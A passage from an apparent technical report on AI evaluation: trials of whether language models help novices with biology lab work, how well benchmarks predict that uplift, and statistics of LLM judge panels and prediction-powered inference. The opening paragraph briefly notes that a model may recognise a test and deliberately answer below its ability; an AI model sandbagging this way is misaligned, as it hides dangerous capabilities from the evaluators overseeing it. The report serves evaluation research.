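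Ruling out danger this way worked only while models scored below experts. It also requires that the score not understate the model's ability. SecureBio lists several ways that could happen: the evaluator may use poor prompts or leave out useful tools, the model may recognise the test and deliberately answer below its ability, or a developer may suppress its model's score on a dangerous skill while the skill keeps improving. Leaked answers have the opposite effect and make the score too high. SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out danger far worse than a false alarm, but r² treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad.

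Real-world usefulness may also rise in jumps. Coding agents spread quickly once they were good enough for ordinary software work, although their benchmark scores had been rising more steadily. If biology has a similar threshold, a line fitted to models below it could badly underestimate how useful the first model above it would be.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

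Participants attempted five tasks, three of which together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
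|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

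There were signs that AI helped people complete individual steps. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps amount to far fewer than 22 independent comparisons, because the same people supply all the results and anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

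The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

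### The same kind of help, measured on a screen

Models helped people much more on tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, using a model for some questions but not for others. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on coding and design problems, either with a model throughout or without one.

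Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, therefore appears to be an odds ratio. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
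| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |

Long-Form Virology was the exception, with no gain from the models. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on. They suspect this removed the need to search for the right source, the step where a model might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result may be only weak evidence about models.

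The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and beginners using them scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.61 and beginners using them scored 0.42. On Humanity's Last Exam, the beginners scored higher, with 0.28 compared with 0.21 for the best model alone, but a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers stopped using the test early. A model's own score can therefore overstate what an inexperienced user will get from it, even on the same questions.

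### Why nobody can calculate the validity

To measure the validity of a biology question set, an evaluator needs several models, each with both a question-set score and a measured uplift. The trial gives one uplift figure for all its models together because participants could switch between them freely, so its 153 participants provide only one observation for this purpose. Counting the internet group as a model that knows nothing would add a second observation, but two are too few to test the relationship because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

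The chat logs record which models each person used, but participants chose the models themselves, and those who picked the best one may also have been better at laboratory work. The models were also all leading ones from the same period, so their scores would have covered a narrow range, weakening any correlation between score and usefulness. The on-screen study has the same limitation, since its participants also had several models at once.

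### How medicine tests a substitute outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about. A trial of a cancer drug may need many years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may instead measure whether tumours stop growing. They call such a substitute a *surrogate endpoint*.

Even when two outcomes are correlated among patients, a drug's effect on one may not predict its effect on the other. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but that patients who took the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

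The stronger check compares effects across many trials. For trial i, let aᵢ be the treatment's effect on the substitute and bᵢ its effect on the final outcome. Researchers fit the line

bᵢ = α + βaᵢ + error,

and the R² of the line is the share of the variance in final effects that the effects on the substitute explain. Each trial is one point on the line, however many patients it has. If R² is high, researchers can run a new trial that measures only the substitute and use the line to predict the final effect. They can also work out how large the effect on the substitute must be before the prediction interval for the final effect excludes zero.

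Researchers estimate both effects in a trial from the same patients, so the two estimates share some error. If the treatment group happens to be healthier, for example, the drug will look better on both outcomes. Researchers have to remove this shared error before they trust R².

### What the same check would take for AI

SecureBio wants to find "correlates of uplift", by analogy with vaccine research, where scientists use immune measurements from blood to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Each model would be one point on a graph of laboratory uplift against question-set score.

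As in the earlier example of predicting agent scores, a correlation of 0.8 across 14 models has a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.93. Fourteen separate trials at $1.9 million each would cost about $27 million and, at two a year, take seven years. A single trial with several groups, each using a different model, would be much faster. The METR post notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding a model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, though each added group still needs enough people. The models tested should include some weak ones to avoid range restriction.

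All the groups could share one internet-only control group. If that group happened to do unusually well, every model's measured uplift would be too low by the same amount, which would not affect the correlation.

Completion of all three core tasks would be a poor outcome for testing how well a question set predicts uplift. With success rates and group sizes like Active Site's, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 3.8 percentage points. If true uplift had a standard deviation of 5 points across models, the reliability of measured uplift would be 25/(25 + 14.5) = 0.63, and even a perfect question set would correlate with it at only 0.80. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the highest expected correlation would be 0.46.

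Counting the steps each person completes would give a more precise outcome, and Hong and colleagues recommend it for future trials. But partial progress is a substitute for finishing the task, so researchers would need to check how well it predicts completion. In the DNA task, the model group was ahead at every step except the last.

### Did the question sets fail to predict uplift?

The trial was too small to be strong evidence that biology benchmarks don't predict real help, though many people took it that way. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. An 80% chance would have required just over 300 people in each group.

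Models in mid-2025 probably helped beginners less with the full laboratory workflow than with questions on a screen, because low power can't explain the whole difference between the two results. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for its odds ratio from about 0.2 to 3.0. The on-screen estimate of 4.16 is above that range.

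It is also unclear what the question sets had predicted, because there is no set formula for converting a benchmark score into a completion rate. People had to make that conversion themselves. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they were known. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The table gives median forecasts.

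| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% of the model group would succeed, since the 95% interval for that group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. It doesn't contradict the forecast that models would multiply the success rate by 2.3, because that figure is inside the interval for the ratio. Much of the forecasters' mistake was that they underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, but the ratio between their two forecasts was close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 for a typical task.

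The users' skill with the models matters too. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although models can interpret images of an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. If so, the question sets could accurately measure what the models can do and still mislead about how much they help users like these. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Heavy use was associated with estimated odds of success 1.39 times as high (interval 0.71 to 2.73), and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

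Some of the failures came from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine the planning stage of the DNA task, a stage that a person can do entirely on a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the model group had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having planned correctly, which gave a completion rate of 21% and suggested that most of them had failed at the bench.

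The people with workable plans may also have been more able, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. But bad advice from the models was evidently part of the problem, along with a lack of practical skill, and a question set can test for bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written prompts than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the important mistakes. In most biology benchmarks, experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner would not use. A benchmark of beginners' real questions, taken from the transcripts, might predict uplift better and would cost little to run.

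The trial's low success rate shows that a model can beat experts on questions without making beginners competent in a laboratory. Models with higher scores might still help more than models with lower scores, but the trial can't show whether they do because it pooled all its models.

### Regular trials to recalibrate the cheap tests

The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using question sets for the models released in between. Each trial would update the estimate of how much laboratory help corresponds to a given question-set score, and evaluators would use that estimate until the next trial. SecureBio similarly proposes using a few well-designed trials to support a much larger programme of cheap testing. It also suggests comparing the trials with the question sets in detail. For example, if one model led participants into a common mistake and another did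 not, evaluators could check whether a benchmark question on the same point separates the two models.

The relation between question-set scores and uplift in the laboratory may change even if the question sets stay the same, because people are getting more used to AI and developers are building better tools around it. Each new trial could give one group a model from the previous trial, which would help to separate these changes from improvements in the models. If the old model now gave more uplift, the users or their tools must have changed, or the new participants must differ from the old ones.

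The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The METR post also says that the scheme would not be enough if the possible harm between two trials were intolerable.

The evidence since the Active Site trial is still limited. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported larger effects in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and the institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The planning result doesn't conflict with Active Site's, because writing a plan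 is closer to the on-screen study than to Active Site's full workflow.

Newer question sets are also closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, including failed experiments and unclear images that many benchmarks leave out. The tasks resemble what a beginner would need help with, but only a trial can show whether they predict uplift better than older question sets do.

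Active Site has planned a second study of beginners for 2026. The study should produce chat logs, notebooks and surveys, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for a research training programme. No results had appeared by early December. After seeing the first trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That would be about five people in a group of 77, one more than in 2025. If the forecast is right, a second trial of the same size could not detect the improvement from the completion rate alone.

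## Panels of AI judges standing in for human judgement

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer but not an essay or a summary. Paying people to grade these is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as an *AI judge*. It may score one answer, compare an answer with a reference, or pick the better of two. The judge's verdict is the proxy, and the human graders' verdict is the target. Because the judge and the humans grade the same items, researchers can identify each of the judge's mistakes and directly measure how often other judges make the same ones.

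A single AI judge has its own quirks, and a popular remedy is to use a panel. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different developers. The paper's panel of three cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. If the judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel most of them. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that in the ideal case, with two possible answers and independent voters who are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added.

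Nine independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time would reach a correct majority 87% of the time. With three possible answers, the wrong votes are split between two of them, so the correct answer would get the most votes about 94% of the time.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The 1,000 pairs came from the MNLI portion of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, and treated the most common human label as correct.

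Kohli then listed each judge's mistakes, with a 1 for a wrong label and a 0 for a right one, and correlated the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391. The formula for the effective number gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Any number of similar judges would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. Five judges already provide 1.96.

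The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best judge, Qwen3-32B. Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns but made their mistakes independently, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 29 items and would almost never all be wrong. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

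### Majority votes under dependence

The effective number describes how much error remains in an average, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that does. It assumes that the chance q of a judge being right varies from item to item, following a beta distribution. If judges have an average accuracy of p and their errors correlate at ρ, the distribution's two parameters are

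α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

Once q is fixed, the votes are independent, so the chance of a correct majority is easy to calculate. Averaging that chance over the distribution of q gives the panel's accuracy.

Kohli's averages, p = 0.675 and ρ = 0.391, give α = 1.05 and β = 0.51. The formula then predicts that all nine judges will be right on 288 items and all nine wrong on 47, close to the actual counts of 290 and 51. It also predicts that at least five judges will be right on 71% of items. With an unlimited number of judges, a majority would be right on 72%, only about one percentage point more.

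Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from each model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and found that the errors in a Qwen3 model's repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. A single vote from the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time. For panels of this kind, predictions of accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions from the formula.

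### Hard items or shared mistakes

Some correlation between judges' mistakes is unavoidable, because all judges make more mistakes on hard items. To see how much this explains, Kohli shuffled each judge's mistakes among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other connection between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. In the simulation of independent judges, letting accuracy vary across three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, and ten levels explained 13.5%.

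As a similar baseline, ten human labels drawn at random for each item had an effective number of 5.8, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every language model. These checks count the resulting mistakes as shared error, which is appropriate because the judges are supposed to stand in for people.

Kohli repeated the test on two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

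| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling more randomly left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46 and lowering accuracy to 69.2%.

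### Better models make more similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, that correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

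In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in a much larger set of models. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

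Their regressions show that this agreement is higher when the models are more accurate or share a developer or base architecture. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on 60% of the questions they both miss. The figure is 74% if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. Sharing a developer adds 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture adds another 8.

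Part of this agreement may come from the questions and the answer key. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so random choice is too low a baseline. A mistake in the answer key also makes strong models appear to fail together, because they all give the correct answer and are all marked wrong. As a model improves, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Even so, an evaluator who picks the most accurate judges should expect their mistakes to overlap more than those of weaker judges.

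### When people disagree too

Kohli's items are unusually ambiguous, and the most common human label isn't always the only reasonable answer. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the dependence between judges. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

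In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave items from the same datasets to 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, rather than treating the majority label as the truth. They then asked how many randomly chosen people would match the full set of 100 labels as closely as the panel did.

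If a proportion hᵢ of people choose label i, the expected squared error of the proportions in a random sample of m people is (1 − Σhᵢ²)/m. On MNLI, 1 − Σhᵢ², the chance that two random people disagree about an item, averages 0.454. The panel's squared error was 0.197, so its 32 judges estimated the proportions as accurately as 0.454/0.197 = 2.3 people would. The panel was as accurate as 3.75 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, was as accurate as 1.5 people.

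Li and colleagues also report larger effective sizes, from 4.2 to 6.5 on the three ChaosNLI datasets, based on how varied the judges' errors are. A panel can make varied errors and still be far from the human answer on average, so the smaller figures matter more to someone who uses the panel's combined verdict. With the original method of counting mistakes against the majority label, the 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, about the same as Kohli's nine judges.

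Having too few human labels per item can make AI judges look more alike than they are, because any error in the combined label counts against every judge at once. When Li and colleagues used only five human labels per item to define the target, their measure of variety on MNLI fell from 4.2 to 3.4, although the judges' answers hadn't changed. A study with one human label per item could therefore substantially overestimate how much AI judges have in common. The earlier correction for a noisy target doesn't apply here, because it assumes the two measurements' errors are independent.

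### Does a panel beat its best member?

Kohli's results seem to conflict with the original case for panels. Kohli attributes this to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average judge, but their results also include scores for the best single judge. They measured how well the panel and each judge agreed with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.763 on one set of factual questions and 0.906 on another, while the best single judges scored 0.749 and 0.902. On a third set, the panel scored slightly lower than the best judge, at 0.867 compared with 0.873. The panel's ranking of chat models also correlated better with human preferences than any single judge's did, at 0.92 compared with 0.88.

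These wins are small, and later studies mostly find that panels do about as well as the best single judge. The best of ten three-judge panels in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), taking the median verdict of several judges was not significantly better than using the best one on any of seven datasets.

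A panel still has a practical advantage when there are no human labels to show which judge is best. On MNLI, Kohli's panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. With labels, an evaluator could have picked the best judge, which alone did as well as the panel on MNLI and 6.5 points better on SNLI.

Labels can also help in choosing a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. In every case they found replacements that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors 25% to 56% more varied by their measure. The added models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. These estimates of the gains are somewhat optimistic because they chose and tested the panels on the same items.

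### Smarter ways to combine votes

Kohli tried several alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Independent judges would have reached 96.3% on AlphaNLI, so the gain closed about 11% of the 7.6-point gap. That was the best stable result on any dataset. Weighting judges by accuracy, which requires labels, added at most 0.2 points. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered AlphaNLI accuracy to 86.2%.

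On MNLI, the panel was wrong on 280 items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of these, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer. On each of the other 229, at least one judge was right, but probably not the same one each time, and fixed weights give each judge the same influence on every item.

Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not the method of combining their votes. But the gap between correlated and independent judges is a harsh standard for these methods, because correlated votes contain less information, so no method could be expected to close the gap completely. Other researchers have had more success with methods designed for dependent judges.

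*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) fits a model with a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. These terms can differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. If judges tended to vote together, whether for yes or for no, only when the true answer was yes, a unanimous "no" would be evidence for yes. A method that assumes judges vote independently would wrongly answer no, however many judges it had. Compared with a simple majority vote of six judges, the paper's method raised accuracy from 80% to 90% at judging relevance, from 69% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% at checking summaries.

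Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate an answer's quality from other features that sway many judges at once, such as its length. They report up to 26.8% less error than a majority vote. On the same dataset, a plain average of the judges' scores was already much better than a majority vote, and *CARE* improved on the average by only 9%. The method also assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length sways them all more, the method could end up measuring length instead. Its two versions sometimes disagree badly. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 54% of the time and the other 70%, compared with 63% for a majority vote, and an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which to trust.

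These results show that a simple majority vote can ignore useful information. Their main comparisons are between ways of combining votes, so they don't establish that a panel would beat its best judge.

### One grader behind several benchmarks

A judge can make many mistakes on individual answers and still rank models well. If it wrongly fails 20% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, a model with a true success rate of p will score 0.2 + 0.6p on average. This shrinks the differences between models but keeps them in the same order. Errors that depend on which model is being graded are more serious, because asking more questions doesn't average them out.

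Kim and colleagues found errors of this kind when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, missing every question the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the weaker model will score 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72%. A stronger model that is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right, will score 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 86% at the same rate of shared wrong answers. The measured gap is then 14 points, although the real gap is 30. Judges also often overrated models from their own developer by more than they overrated others, which can change the ranking.

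If the same judge grades several benchmarks, these biases recur on all of them. Suppose differences in capability account for 49% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, the judge's bias towards particular models for 25%, and unrelated errors for the other 26%. Two such benchmarks will correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. An evaluator who assumes the benchmarks' errors are independent would conclude that capability explains 74% of the variance in each, rather than 49%. The table shows how much of the variance in capability an average of ten such benchmarks would explain.

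| Who grades the ten benchmarks | Combined share |
|---|---|
| One judge | 0.64 |
| Two judges with unrelated biases, five benchmarks each | 0.76 |
| A panel of nine on every benchmark, with biases correlating at 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Ten judges with unrelated biases, one benchmark each | 0.91 |

The third row uses Kohli's correlation between judges' mistakes on individual items. Their biases towards whole models could be more or less correlated than that. Verga and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a panel reduces these biases. On multi-step questions, they compared the accuracy that the panel and each single judge assigned to various models with the accuracy human graders assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the single judge with the largest spread. A panel may therefore be more useful for comparing models than its record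 on individual answers suggests.

An evaluator can check whether using the same judge for two benchmarks raises the correlation between their scores by having a second judge regrade one of them and seeing whether the correlation falls. In the example, it would fall from 0.74 to 0.49 if the judges' biases were unrelated. A smaller fall is harder to interpret, because the second judge may share some of the first one's biases. Detecting a bias that all the available judges share requires human grades for a sample of the answers.

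## Cheap scores combined with a few expensive measurements

An evaluator can use a sample of human grades both to reveal an AI judge's bias and to correct the judge's average. The corrected average is more precise than an average of the human grades alone. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades is the proportion by which the judge's scores reduce the number of human grades needed for the same precision.

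Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and a judge grades every answer. People also grade 100 answers, chosen at random. They approve 65% of these, and the judge approves 74%. But the judge approves only 70% of the other 9,900 answers, so the sample probably contains more good answers than the full set does. The human figure of 65% should come down a little:

estimate = 65 + λ × (70 − 74).

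The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 62.2%.

### What a correlation saves

Let n be the number of answers with both kinds of grade and N the number with only the judge's. Human grades have variance σ², the judge's grades have variance τ², and the two correlate at ρ. The variance of the estimate is then

σ²/n − 2λρστ/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N).

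The first term is the error in the human average. The second is the part that the judge's grades cancel, and the third is the noise they add. The total is smallest when λ = (ρσ/τ) × N/(n + N), which gives

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

If N is much larger than n, the variance is close to (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²). The evaluator can then match the precision of n labels alone using only n(1 − ρ²) labels, or keep all n labels and get the precision that n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give alone.

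| ρ | 100 labels are worth, N = 100 | N = 900 | N unlimited | Labels saved, N unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 132 | 179 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 168 | 369 | 526 | 81% |

In the example, if ρ is 0.7, the standard error falls from 4.8 points to 3.4. More cheap grades can't reduce it much further, because the remaining error comes from having only 100 human grades.

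People who run simulations call the cheap score a *control variate*. In AI research, the method is better known as *prediction-powered inference*, a name from 2023. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) connects it to much older work in medicine and economics. In one of the paper's examples, economists had household-reported incomes for everyone in a survey, but employer-reported earnings only for people who gave their social security numbers.

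### Correlation across answers and across models

In these formulas, ρ is a correlation across one model's answers. It is high when the judge tends to approve the same answers as people. Validity is a correlation across models, and either can be high while the other is low.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that biased judges can distort comparisons between models, but frequent mistakes alone need not. They simulated a judge for MMLU that identified the right option 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its mistakes affected all of them alike. But for a model that is right on 80% of questions, ρ is only 0.37, so the judge would save just 14% of the labels.

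In an invented example of the reverse, model A gives good answers to 60% of questions and model B to 62%. The judge approves all of A's good answers and 10% of its bad ones, so A scores 64%. It approves 95% of B's good answers and none of its bad ones, so B scores 59%. The judge's ρ is 0.92 for A and 0.94 for B, but it scores A, the worse model, five points higher. With human labels for both models, an evaluator could correct the two scores using less than 20% of the usual number of labels.

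Comparing two models requires yet another ρ. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) study machine-translation systems that translate the same sentences in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The saving in human annotation is the squared correlation between the human score differences and the automatic score differences. A metric that only detects which sentences are hard may have a high ρ for each system separately, but it would save nothing in a comparison, because a sentence's difficulty affects both systems and cancels out in the difference.

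Noise in the human grades also reduces the saving. Correcting for that noise made sense when measuring how well a proxy tracks true capability, but here it would overstate the saving, because somebody has to pay for enough labels to average the noise out. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes on LMArena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. If each side wins half the votes and there are no ties, ρ is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, and the saving is 13%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that evaluators have to keep collecting human votes even with a highly accurate judge, because no judge can reproduce every individual's preferences.

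### Why a bad judge does no harm

If people grade a random sample, the judge's average grade on that sample has the same expected value as its average on the rest. The correction is therefore zero on average, whatever the judge's grades measure, and the estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. A judge that approves everything adds no information. Gao and colleagues point out that a judge that prefers bad answers is useful, because λ becomes negative and ρ² is still positive.

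The original version of prediction-powered inference fixed λ at 1. Its estimate is still unbiased but can be less precise than one from the human grades alone. If the human grades and cheap scores have equal variance and N is large, this happens whenever ρ is below 0.5. With the best λ, the cheap scores never increase the estimate's variance.

An older method estimates how often the judge fails good answers and passes bad ones, then uses those error rates to calculate the model's success rate from the judge's average score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is less precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference, even when the latter fixes λ at 1.

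### What breaks the guarantee

The labelled answers must resemble the rest. Suppose a judge overrates coding answers by 10 points and other answers not at all. Half of all the answers involve coding, but the graders avoid these, so they make up only a tenth of the labelled answers. The judge's average bias is 5 points, but the estimate from the labelled sample is only 1 point, so with λ = 1 the final estimate is 4 points too high. Labelling more answers in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval without removing the error. The economists' earnings data carry the same risk, since people who give their social security numbers may differ from people who don't.

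For the same reason, an evaluator can't measure a judge's bias on last year's model and subtract it from this year's. The bias can vary greatly between models, so each new one needs its own labels.

Fitting λ to very few labels causes a different problem. If the same labels supply both λ and the human average, the estimate has a small bias. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, found this bias negligible in their data. The fitted weight also adds variance. For normally distributed scores and a large N, a standard result multiplies the variance by

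(n − 2)/(n − q − 2),

where q is the number of weights. Fitting one weight costs 14% with 10 labels and about 1% with 100. Fitting five weights with 10 labels multiplies the variance by 2.7, so five judges would have to explain more than 62% of the variance in human grades just to break even.

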